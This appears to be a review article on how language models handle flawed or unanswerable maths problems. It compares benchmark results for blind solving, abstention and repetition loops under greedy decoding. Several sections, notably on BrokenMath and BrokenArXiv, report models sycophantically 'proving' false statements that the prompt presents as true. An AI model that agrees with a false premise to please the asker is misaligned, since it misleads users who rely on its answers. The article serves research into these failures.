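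People also miss some flaws, so a model doesn't need a perfect score to match them. In an online experiment, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) asked participants to decide whether questions were answerable. They recognised answerable mathematics questions better than unanswerable ones, even though they could see from the response options that some questions had no definite answer.

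### A protocol for counting stalls

A direct measurement of stalls would start with three versions of each problem: the original, a flawed edit and a sound edit of similar size. If the flaw leads to an endless decimal, the sound edit should too. The prompt should not mention that a problem might be flawed.

Researchers should run every model at temperature 0 and at the temperature its developer recommends, collecting several responses per problem at the recommended temperature. They should give all models the same token limit where the models' designs allow it. When a response reaches the limit, they should let the model continue for the same number of tokens again, if it can, to distinguish a slow response from one that is making no progress.

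Each response would then receive exactly one label:

| Outcome | Content of the response | If the problem is flawed | If the problem is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection or question | Identifies a flaw or asks for clarification | Success, if the reason is right | False alarm |
| Open repair | States a correction, then solves the new problem | Success, if the correction is sensible | False alarm |
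| Bare refusal | Declines without a reason | Partial success | Failure |
| Plain answer | Gives an answer and mentions no flaw | Blind solving or silent repair | Correct or incorrect |
| Stall | Contains no answer, objection, question or refusal | Failure | Failure |

For each stall, the researchers would also record whether the model stopped by itself or reached the limit, and whether the text contains a loop. Repetition and entropy could help find likely stalls, but the label should depend on what the response contains.

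Two people should label a random sample of responses from every model, along with every suspected stall, without knowing which model wrote each response. A language model judge could label the rest, provided the researchers publish a table comparing its labels with the human labels for each outcome. Stalls may be rare, so the judge could miss all of them and still appear highly accurate.

The main result would be the rate of each outcome on each version of the problems, broken down by kind of flaw and by temperature. If a model stalled on 6 percent of flawed problems and 1 percent of their sound edits, the flaw would account for about 5 percentage points of the stall rate. Measuring rates this low takes many problems. With one response to each of UMP's 1,129 flawed problems, a stall rate of 2 percent would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points. With 100 problems, the margin would be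 about 2.7 points, too wide to distinguish a rare failure from one that never happens.

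## How often do math-specialised models miss the flaw?

Ma and colleagues tested five math-specialised models on the UMP benchmark, and the models earned between 11 and 34 percent of the points available for catching flaws. On Rahman and colleagues' FaultyMath benchmark, two older math-specialised models detected 10 and 5 percent of the flaws. Some general-purpose models did just as badly, so specialised training is not clearly the cause.

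### Scores on the UMP benchmark

| Model | Class | Accuracy on sound problems | Absolute score on flawed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 0.863 | 0.607 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General-purpose | 0.858 | 0.429 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | General-purpose | 0.794 | 0.335 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General-purpose | 0.714 | 0.218 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Math-specialised | 0.800 | 0.343 |
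| NuminaMath-7B-CoT | Math-specialised | 0.639 | 0.276 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math-specialised | 0.894 | 0.267 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Math-specialised | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | Math-specialised | 0.566 | 0.110 |

The six general-purpose models in the study average 0.45 on flawed problems and the five math-specialised ones average 0.23. Much of that difference comes from size. The math-specialised models all have 7 billion parameters or fewer, while the general-purpose group includes the large commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Counting only the three general-purpose models with 8 billion parameters or fewer lowers that group's average to 0.33 and the gap from 0.22 to 0.10.

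Ma and colleagues' claim that math-specialised models excel on sound problems is true only of the two Qwen models. The other three solve fewer sound problems than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no mathematical specialisation.

### Is specialisation to blame?

The best evidence that math specialisation makes models miss flaws comes from two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves slightly more of the sound problems than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but scores 0.16 lower on the flawed ones. Both were built from the same base model, so neither size nor basic training explains the difference, and with 1,129 problems a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. The gap also remains on flawed problems whose originals each model can solve, where the math model scores 0.276 and the general model 0.445, so it isn't explained by an inability to do the mathematics.

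About four fifths of the gap between the math model and the general-purpose model comes from grade-school word problems, which make up 60 percent of the benchmark. The math model scores 0.222 on these and the general-purpose model 0.440. Their scores are closer on the more formal problems taken from MATH, at 0.348 and 0.428. The math model solves 96 percent of the sound grade-school problems, so it falls furthest behind on the type of problem it solves most reliably. Many of the grade-school problems are about people, money or food, and spotting the flaw may take common sense more than mathematical skill.

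Even this pair doesn't isolate the effect of mathematical training. Alibaba tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but not Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to follow instructions on all kinds of subjects. The gap could come from something the math model lost or something only the general-purpose model gained.

Other results in the table count against a simple link between specialisation and missed flaws. The general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 0.218, lower than three of the five math-specialised models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scores 0.343, well above the 7-billion-parameter model in the same series and slightly above the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is twice its size.

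Ma and colleagues did not test a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, which would be the natural comparison for the small math model. If that model scored below 0.343, mathematical training would have improved detection at that size, whereas a score well above 0.343 would mean that the training reduced detection, though by less than in the large model.

DeepSeek-Math-7B and MetaMath-Mistral-7B have the lowest scores in the study, but the study includes no general-purpose counterpart for either. They are also weak at mathematics compared with the other models, and MetaMath fails 43 percent of the sound problems. Counting only problems whose originals they can solve raises their scores only slightly, to 0.177 and 0.143 respectively. They clearly miss flaws even when they can solve the original problem, but it is unknown whether they did so before their mathematical training.

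### Earlier results from FaultyMath

Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024, when they tested ten models on 363 flawed problems. The table shows five of them. The hint columns give the share of flaws the models noticed when the prompt hinted, correctly or misleadingly, at whether the problem was solvable.

| Model | Solves on MATH | Notices flaw, no hint | With correct hint | With misleading hint |
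|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.5% | 33.3% | 95.9% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4 | 52.9% | 31.4% | 63.4% | 28.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 50.4% | 7.2% | 79.1% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 51.7% | 10.2% | 69.4% | 9.4% |
| InternLM2-Math-20B | 37.7% | 5.0% | 59.0% | 10.2% |

DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL solved almost as many sound MATH problems as GPT-4 but identified only a third as many flaws. This gap is weak evidence that specialised training makes a model less critical, because a general-purpose model had similar results. Llama-3-70B, which is about ten times the size of DeepSeek-Math, also solved about half the MATH problems and identified 7.2 percent of the flaws, compared with 10.2 percent for DeepSeek-Math. That difference is too small to rank the two, given how often the judge disagreed with human reviewers.

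People also found these flaws hard to notice. Fifteen graduate students each had 72 hours to solve ten of the problems without AI tools, and they did not know the problems were flawed. They noticed 21.3 percent of the flaws, slightly more than the ten models' average of 19.7 percent.

These figures are low partly because the benchmark contains only flaws that GPT-4 labelled as missed on its first attempt. GPT-4 still detected 31.4 percent of them later without a hint, perhaps because its responses vary between attempts or because some of those labels were wrong. GPT-4 also judged the answers in the main test, so its own score may be too high.

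### What a hint can and cannot show

The correct hint was that the problem "can be a false and unsolvable math problem", and the misleading hint was that the problem was valid and solvable.

One problem involves two consecutive even numbers whose squares differ by 58. No such numbers exist, because the difference must be a multiple of 4. Without a hint, Claude 3 Opus calculated that the smaller number was 13.5, replaced it with 14 and gave the sum of the two numbers as 30. With the correct hint, it did the same algebra and reached 13.5 again, but concluded that the problem had no solution. The model could already do the algebra, so the hint changed only how it handled the impossible result.

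The two math-specialised models improved by 59 and 54 percentage points with the correct hint, and DeepSeek-Math overtook GPT-4. Both specialised models can evidently write that a problem is unsolvable when the prompt raises the possibility, so inability alone does not explain why they fail to do so without a hint.

The results with the hint do not show that the models found the flaws, though. Every problem in FaultyMath is flawed, so a model that always agreed with the hint would score 100 percent, and Rahman and colleagues did not try the hint on sound problems. They also asked the judge only whether the response had identified the problem as unsolvable, and did not give it an explanation of the flaw to check against.

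The team hand-checked some explanations from the three models that noticed the most flaws, using only 21 problems on which all three had succeeded. Nearly all the explanations were correct. The check didn't cover either math-specialised model.

Another test in the same study suggests caution. The team asked each model directly whether a problem was "false and unsolvable" and, separately, whether it was "valid and solvable". The correct answers were yes to the first question and no to the second. DeepSeek-Math was right on 17.1 percent of the problems with the first wording and 8.0 percent with the second, and InternLM2-Math on 32.0 and 9.4 percent. Both did far worse than with the hint, even though these questions also raised the possibility of a flaw.

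Part of the reason may be that a one-word answer leaves no room to work through the problem first. Asked whether the even-numbers problem was unsolvable, Claude 3 Opus answered no, then did the algebra and found 13.5. Gemini 1.5 Pro ignored the requested format, did the algebra first and answered correctly. It was the only one of the ten models to score above 40 percent with either wording, so this weakness was not limited to math-specialised models.

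Six of the ten models scored slightly or clearly higher with a misleading hint than with no hint. InternLM2-Math rose from 5.0 to 10.2 percent, DeepSeek-Math barely changed, and the largest drop was GPT-4's, at 3.3 points. These scores don't support Rahman and colleagues' conclusion that misleading hints easily fooled the models. The most likely explanation is that the models already treated most problems as sound, so a hint that they were sound made little difference.

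A misleading hint may still affect how a model goes wrong. When told that the even-numbers problem was valid, Gemini listed the differences between squares of successive even numbers as 4, 12, 20, up to 52. It then gave the next difference, 16² − 14², as 58 instead of 60. The wrong value would have made the problem solvable.

### False theorems from competitions

Newer benchmarks use harder mathematics and test stronger models. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) contains 504 false statements for models to prove, made by altering problems from 2025 competitions. In one altered problem from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, the task is to prove that a certain kind of polynomial has no nonreal roots, when the original task was to prove that it has at least one.

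Asking a model to prove a false statement puts more pressure on it than most UMP problems do, because the request itself presents the statement as true. The team calls it sycophancy when a model accepts the statement and produces a supposed proof. GPT-5 did this for 29.0 percent of the statements, the lowest rate among the ten models tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest, at 70.2 percent.

Models that solved more of the original problems were generally less sycophantic, but there were clear exceptions. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 48.4 percent of the original problems, the third-best result, but accepted more false statements than any other model. Qwen3-235B solved more of the original problems than Qwen3-4B, which has about a sixtieth of its parameters, but it accepted 65.1 percent of the false statements, compared with 55.6 percent for the smaller model.

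On the proof problems, Petrov and colleagues also compared statements whose originals a model had solved with those it had not:

| Model | False statements accepted, original solved | False statements accepted, original not solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.6% | 83.5% |

As on UMP, most models did worse on the altered version when they could not solve the original, but GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted about the same share of false statements whether or not it had solved the originals. GPT-5 "proved" more than a fifth of the false statements whose originals it had solved, so being able to solve a problem isn't enough to catch a flaw in its altered version.

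The team then presented the false theorems as the models' own work. They asked a model to invent a theorem, replaced its reply with a false one from the benchmark and asked for a proof. Sycophancy rose by as much as 15.6 percentage points. Developers who use one model both to write and to solve practice problems therefore cannot rely on it to catch its own flawed ones.

### Flaws that mathematicians made by accident

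The flaws in UMP, FaultyMath and BrokenMath are deliberate edits, mostly written by a language model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected accidental ones in *Soohak*. They paid mathematicians and students to write new problems, then built a test from 99 submissions they had rejected for contradictions, missing assumptions or the lack of a unique answer. A response succeeds only if it explains that the problem has no well-defined answer as written, so a refusal that doesn't engage with the mathematics fails.

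None of the eleven models reached an average of 50 percent over three attempts per problem. GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, came closest with 49.5 percent, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 43.8 and GPT-5 with 43.1. With 99 problems, each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the scores don't reliably rank the top models. Son and colleagues did not give these problems to their human teams, so there is no human score.

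The results were very different on the benchmark's 340 hardest sound problems, where Gemini 3 Pro led with 30.4 percent and GLM-5 scored 9.6. More computation helped only on the sound problems. When Son and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B a higher reasoning setting and five times as many tokens, the share of hard sound problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5 to 29.7 percent. On the flawed problems, the same measure fell from 60.6 to 55.6 percent.

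Qwen3-235B did worst by far, recognising the flaw in only 8 of 297 responses. Qwen3-4B, from the same release, recognised 24 percent of the flaws at least once in three attempts, compared with 5 percent for the larger model. The larger model often ran short of tokens, so some of its failures may have been responses that were cut off, but a token limit five times higher raised its figure only to 9 percent.

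A larger Qwen model did worse than a smaller one on UMP, BrokenMath and Soohak. Larger models do not always do worse, since the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved on UMP from 3 to 7 billion parameters. But Qwen3-235B is not math-specialised, so specialisation may not fully explain the low score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### The models of late 2026

The best current models rarely claim to have proved something false. In BrokenArXiv, a benchmark described in *Beyond Benchmarks*, models are asked to prove false statements drawn from recent mathematical research. Since August 2026, these statements have been claims that researchers made or considered plausible before a new paper refuted them.

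The benchmark currently scores each answer from zero to three points. A silent repair earns one point and admitting an incomplete proof earns two, so a model that always declined to answer would score 66.7 percent.

| Model | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% |
| Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
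| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 49.7% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

Models improved quickly over the year. In March, they regularly claimed to have proved false statements. In August, GPT-6 Astra did not do so once in 168 responses, even though the statements were harder. It called the statement false in 77 responses and reported being unable to prove it in the other 91.

A model could achieve this by doubting everything, so the team also gave GPT-6.1 Sol true statements from the same papers:

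| Response from GPT-6.1 Sol | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a full proof | 70 | 2 |
| Admits an incomplete proof | 34 | 49 |
| Rejects the statement | 2 | 55 |

The model rarely rejected true statements, so its good score on false ones does not come from rejecting statements indiscriminately. All four errors about whether a statement was true concerned the same question, and each time the model relied on a theorem published in 1996 that the new paper had shown to be wrong.

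Other current models do much worse. On the September statements, Grok 4.7 scored 27.7 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26.7 percent. Gemini 4 Argon scored between 82 and 88 percent in the three months on research questions with a definite answer, about as well as Opus 5.5. But it fell further behind Opus 5.5 on false statements each month, and in October it scored only about half as much. A frontier model that is not specialised in mathematics can evidently be much better at solving problems than at questioning them.

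BrokenArXiv does not cover every kind of flaw. A model that recognises a refuted conjecture may still overlook a missing price in a word problem or a length given in grams. The prompt also asks for a proof, which encourages blind solving more than a neutral question would. In March, the team tried a version that let models disprove the statement instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview classified 81 percent of true statements correctly but only 61 percent of false ones, so it leaned towards accepting claims even when the prompt allowed it to reject them.

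The published results from BrokenMath, Soohak and BrokenArXiv include no math-specialised models. DeepSeek has continued its mathematical series with DeepSeekMath-V2, but *Beyond Benchmarks* mentions only that model's scaffold, a procedure for organising a model's work on proofs. A different DeepSeek model used the scaffold to score 86 percent on the 2025 Putnam competition, which contains no flawed problems.

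The closest thing to a newer math-specialised model in these studies comes from a small experiment by the BrokenArXiv team. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a general-purpose model, on solutions to almost 6,000 research-level questions, some of them true-or-false. Its accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points on questions with a definite answer and by 10.6 points on telling true statements from false ones. Further training on mathematics can therefore make a model better at recognising false claims, at least when the training material contains some.

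## Why does a model repeat itself instead of finishing?

A loop usually starts when the most probable next step is to repeat something, and it continues because each repetition makes another more probable. Under greedy decoding, the model cannot leave the loop. This may explain the string of sixes in the votes problem, but nobody has tested that explanation.

### Each repetition makes the next more probable

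Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to repetition in 2020 by showing that the language models of the time often wrote bland, repetitive text at low temperatures.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability that a model will repeat it again. They gave a model with 750 million parameters up to 100 consecutive copies of a sentence and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. For example, they could check whether "oranges" was more probable after "I love oranges. I love" than after the first "I love". They did this with 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random words.

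One earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90 percent of its tokens. Further copies raised the probability more, until it levelled off. The effect appeared even in the random strings, but it was stronger for sentences that already had a high probability. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so its output is especially prone to loops.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a model repeats itself because it learns to copy earlier text as a shortcut. Copying is often right, since names and set phrases recur throughout a document, but the model overuses it. Imitation of human writing can't be the whole explanation, because people almost never write the same sentence twice in a row.

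### Greedy decoding offers no way out

The chance that a loop survives is the product of the chances of continuing it at each step, as *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) points out. Suppose that a model repeating one token gives the next repeat a probability of 90 percent, and a token that would end the loop the other 10 percent:

| Temperature | Chance of continuing at each step | Chance of still looping after 20 steps |
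|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 12% |
| 0.6 | 97.5% | 60% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 100% |

Real loops are harder to leave than this, because the chance of continuing rises as the loop goes on. Under greedy decoding, this makes another token less and less likely to overtake the repeating one.

*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes how repetition slowed a company's system for interpreting the code of financial software. Whenever the model started repeating itself, it kept writing until it reached the token limit. Work that normally took 28 minutes took 40 to 160 minutes.

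### Which models loop, and on which problems

Self-reinforcement explains why loops last, but not why some models fall into them much more often than others. Pipis, Garg and colleagues investigated this difference in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*. They gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They used no repetition penalty and counted loops by the strict 30-token rule.

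Every model looped at temperature zero:

| Model | Learned from the responses of | Responses that looped |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | (the teacher of the two above) | 4% |
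| Phi-4-reasoning | OpenAI's o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini, then light RL | 45% |

Smaller models looped more than larger ones from the same family, and the OpenThinker3 students looped more than their teacher. Models also tended to loop more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its responses to the problems it found hardest and 13 percent of its responses to the easiest. Only the two Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems, because they often started looping after presenting the answer.

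Each model gave 1,200 responses, but the effective sample behind these percentages is closer to 60, because the 20 responses to each problem are nearly identical at temperature zero. The comparison of hard and easy problems uses only 20 of each. Still, a gap as wide as 76 to 37 percent is unlikely to be due to chance.

Pipis and colleagues attribute looping to errors in learning. A student model that learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher. They propose two ways an imperfect student could end up looping.

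### When the right step is hard to learn

Suppose a student model learns from solutions that, at a certain point, take the right next step 70 percent of the time and go back over an earlier step 30 percent of the time. The right step is one of five, all equally common, and the student cannot tell which one each problem needs. Going back looks the same in every problem, so it is easy to learn.

Across all the problems, the solutions the student trains on take the backward step in 30 percent of cases and each of the five forward steps in 14 percent. The student does best in training when it gives each step a probability equal to its share. Greedy decoding then picks the backward step because it is the most likely single step, even though the solutions moved forward 70 percent of the time. Each time the student returns to the same point, greedy decoding picks the backward step again.

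Proposition 3.1 in the paper states this in general. Let $p$ be the share of the easy step in the training data and $n$ the number of hard steps the student can't tell apart. If the student gives the easy step probability $q_0$ and the hard steps $q_1$ to $q_n$, its average training loss is

$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The loss is lowest when $q_0 = p$ and every other $q_i = (1-p)/n$, so greedy decoding repeats whenever $p > (1-p)/n$. With $p = 0.3$, three indistinguishable steps are enough to cause repetition, because each gets a probability of only 0.233.

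The argument assumes a student that ignores what it has already written, but real language models use that text. The team therefore trained a small network on an artificial task. A path runs from a starting point to a junction, where five branches lead off and only one reaches the goal. The training examples were walks that moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The correct branch was hard to learn. With greedy decoding, the network mostly moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5 percent of trials, compared with the 20 percent expected from picking a branch at random. When the team shortened the branches, which made the correct one easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared.

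In the same task, replacing one training example in a thousand with a walk that looped endlessly between start and junction was enough to produce the self-reinforcing effect. Once the network had jumped back repeatedly, it became almost certain to do so again. Without those examples, the probability of jumping back did not build up. A few stretches of repeated text in a real training corpus might have a similar effect.

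This mechanism is harder to show in real solutions, but one response from OpenThinker3-1.5B fits it well. The problem involved pairing letters into two-letter words, and the model kept restating that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order. The team cut the response off where the final loop began and had the student and its teacher continue it greedily, five times each. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. The team also sampled 50 continuations from each at a temperature of 0.7, and another model judged that 34 of the teacher's contained a useful insight, compared with 1 of the student's.

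### When the same mistake keeps coming back

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In a second version of the task, each training walk took one of the five branches at random, followed it to its end, and returned to the start if that branch was wrong. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 20 percent.

The trained network gave some branches a probability slightly above 20 percent and others slightly below. These small errors persisted, and 80 percent of the time the most probable branch was the same as on the previous visit to the junction. If the errors had changed at every visit, they would have done little harm, because a different branch would have been most probable each time. With greedy decoding, the network took its most-visited branch almost 12 times per trial on average and reached the goal in only 44 percent of trials.

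Copying alone does not explain the network's repeated choices. Its second-ranked option also stayed the same 60 percent of the time, and greedy decoding never selects that option, so there was no earlier selection to copy.

OpenThinker3-1.5B showed a similar pattern when counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. An error in its working implied that the last digit had to be 0, which the problem rules out. The model noted the contradiction and restarted several times, making the same error and reaching the same contradiction each time. On a flawed problem, the contradiction would come from the problem itself, so restarting could not remove it.

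### What a higher temperature fixes

All nine reasoning models looped less as the temperature rose, and the developers of several recommend against low temperatures for this reason. A higher temperature makes the software choose more randomly from the model's probabilities, but it doesn't correct those probabilities.

In the example with the 70 and 30 percent shares, a student at temperature 1 goes back only 30 percent of the time, so it soon leaves the loop. But it takes the right step only 14 percent of the time, so it would need about seven attempts on average, while a perfect learner would need fewer than two.

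The artificial tasks bear this out:

| Task, at temperature 1 | Average length, trained network | Average length, perfect learner |
|---|---|---|
| Right branch hard to learn | 67.4 | 24.6 |
| Small persistent errors | 29.6 | 29.9 |

In the first row, the training walks also tried some wrong branches. A higher temperature almost completely fixed the small errors. For the large ones, it was what Pipis and colleagues call a stopgap. The network escaped its loops but wandered, and it reached the goal in 72 percent of trials, when a perfect learner would almost always succeed. Real models behaved similarly. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped but still wrote longer responses than their teacher.

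A high temperature doesn't guarantee that the repetition will stop, because most software discards improbable tokens before it picks one. A common rule, top-p, keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set total, such as 90 percent. Once the repeating token has a probability above 90 percent, it is the only candidate left, so it is always picked, as it would be under greedy decoding.

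*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) provides evidence that the rule for discarding tokens affects how often a model loops. With one strict rule, 75 percent of long texts ended in loops even at temperature 2. The share fell to 2 percent when the software always kept at least the two most probable tokens.

Operators can also use a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared or that would extend a repeated sequence. This also reduces repetition without fixing its cause. In the same study, a penalty called DRY cut the share of looping texts at temperature 1 from at least 95 percent to between 27 and 38 percent, but the texts were hardly any better. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* found that DRY lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 14.2 percentage points.

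Penalties can also spoil text that ought to repeat. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) gives the example of a model that wrote "I cannot help with thus" under a strong penalty. A penalty might also turn a correct 6 in a recurring decimal into a wrong digit.

### Loops made of digits

Very regular text, such as a long decimal, seems particularly prone to loops. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* reports that at default settings, the small general-purpose model Qwen3-4B never looped when asked for prose but looped in 21 percent of responses to prompts for structured output.

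Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, come closest to testing the kind of loop in the votes response. Their benchmark, LoopBench, has 700 problems, none of them chosen for being flawed. Of these, 300 require long calculations, such as dividing 1 by 13,631 to 350 decimal places, and the rest are puzzles. The team counted repeated digits and repeated sentences separately. Two of the models they tested are useful for comparison here:

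| Temperature | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: digits | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: sentences | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: digits | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 1.4% | 30.6% | 61.4% |
| 0.6 | 19.0% | 0.8% | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| 1.0 | 14.6% | 2.6% | 14.9% | 3.9% |

Sentence loops mainly affected reasoning models, whereas digit loops affected every class of model in the study. A model can therefore get stuck repeating digits without long chains of thought or specialised training in mathematics. On AIME problems, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced no digit loops at temperatures 0.1 and 1.0 and very few at 0.6, so the type of calculation matters.

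Duan and colleagues studied two models to find out why such loops last. When a model chooses its next token, it gives different weights to the earlier tokens, a process called attention. Both models gave most of their attention to the very beginning of the text and the most recent tokens. Once repeated digits fill the recent part, the model has little to use except the repetition, and the next digit becomes almost certain.

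The loop rates in the table probably overstate the problem. The team counted repeated digits as a loop when they exceeded 500 tokens, reasoning that no problem required more than 500 digits. But one of their printed examples requires the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer contains 700 zeros and, if each digit is a token, counts as a loop.

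The effect of temperature is also less clear than it looks, because the team changed the rules for discarding tokens at the same time. At temperature 1 they used top-p sampling with a 90 percent cutoff, which can keep the model from leaving a loop and may be why some digit loops survived. But they also applied a mild repetition penalty throughout, and without it there might have been more loops.

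### A possible explanation of the votes response

LoopBench includes no math-specialised models, and the votes problem does not require hundreds of digits, so the explanation below is an inference from work on other models and other problems.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct began to write 200/3 as a decimal, another 6 was always an easy continuation, but the model could reasonably stop in four ways: rounding, adding three dots, giving the fraction or raising an objection. Suppose that after 66.666 it gave another 6 a probability of 40 percent and each way of stopping 15 percent. Stopping would be more likely overall, but greedy decoding, which Ma and colleagues used for this model, picks the single most likely continuation, so it would write another 6.

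The arithmetic is the same as in Proposition 3.1, but the split in probability need not come from a learning error. If people end decimals in many different ways, even a perfectly trained model would divide its probability among those endings, and greedy decoding could still get stuck in repetition.

An even split overstates the probability of the objection. The Qwen team selected and rewarded solutions largely by their final answers, so the training data probably contained few solutions that stop to reject the problem. With so few examples, the model would give the objection a very low probability. The self-reinforcing effect would then make it keep writing sixes until it reached the token limit.

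On this account, the flaw leads to repetition because it produces a decimal that never ends, not because two thirds of a vote is impossible. Sound problems about votes have whole-number answers, so they rarely lead the model to write such a decimal.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. Pipis and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same series, on the AIME problems, and it looped very little with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding alone is not enough to make these models loop, even on difficult mathematics. AIME answers are always whole numbers, though, so the problems may seldom have led to an endless decimal. The explanation also has to account for why a model so good at arithmetic doesn't get stuck on every recurring decimal. Perhaps another 6 and a rounded figure usually have similar probabilities, and small differences in wording determine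 which one the model writes.

One way to test this explanation is to run the model at several temperatures on pairs like the votes and litres problems, where one is flawed and one is sound but both involve recurring decimals. If the explanation is right, the model should sometimes loop on both kinds of problem at temperature zero and nearly always finish both at higher temperatures. Finishing the votes problem would then usually mean blind solving, since raising the temperature doesn't give the model any knowledge about voting. If the model instead looped only on the flawed problems, and kept looping at higher temperatures, that would suggest the flaw causes the loops.

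Another test would take less work because it needs no new responses. Researchers could give the model its own working with 3, 10 and 30 sixes already written, and measure the probability that it writes another. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* applies this technique to other loops. They could then change the votes to litres and repeat the measurement. If the probability rose equally in both versions, the repeated digits themselves would be causing the loop. If it were much higher for votes from the third digit on, the model would be responding to something about the flawed problem.

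## How do reasoning models get stuck on flawed problems?

Reasoning models often write early in their chain of thought that something is wrong with a flawed problem, but still try to solve it. Some keep reconsidering the problem until they reach the token limit. Others choose an interpretation and give an answer that doesn't mention the flaw. In the votes problem, by contrast, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote nothing to suggest that a fraction of a vote was odd.

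### Missing facts and longer responses

In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied problems that lack a fact needed to reach a single answer. Their simplest question was "What is the value of a?", with no other information. DeepSeek-R1 generated thousands of tokens over several minutes before answering 2.

The team built 50 formulas with undefined variables, 300 elementary word problems that end with a question from a different problem, 582 grade-school problems with one number removed, and 58 competition problems with one premise removed. They gave these to five general-purpose and seven reasoning models, and also ran the sound originals of the grade-school and competition problems. GPT-4o judged whether each response identified the missing fact and either declined to answer or asked for it. These are some of the results for the grade-school problems:

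| Model | Class | Tokens, sound problem | Tokens, fact missing | Abstains when fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | General-purpose | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | General-purpose | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
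| o1 | Reasoning | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |

Most reasoning models wrote roughly two to four times as much when a fact was missing, while the general-purpose models wrote slightly less. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct are the most telling comparison because they share a base model. R1-Distill, the reasoning model, wrote ten times as much about the flawed problems and abstained just over half as often. OpenAI's o1 is an exception because it abstained more often than any other model in the study, though it also wrote more than twice as much when a fact was missing.

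The general-purpose models did better than most reasoning models, but they still missed about half the flaws. On the competition problems, Gemini 1.5 abstained 5.8 percent of the time, compared with 30.8 percent for o1. A short response that misses the flaw is blind solving, so brevity alone doesn't show that a model understood the problem.

Much of the extra text consists of second thoughts. Ma and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models used three to four times as many reflective phrases on flawed problems, although longer responses tend to contain more of them anyway. Length doesn't seem to explain the whole increase, because Fan and colleagues found that when a fact was missing, DeepSeek-R1's responses became 2.6 times as long, while the word "but" appeared almost seven times as often and "alternatively" ten times as often.

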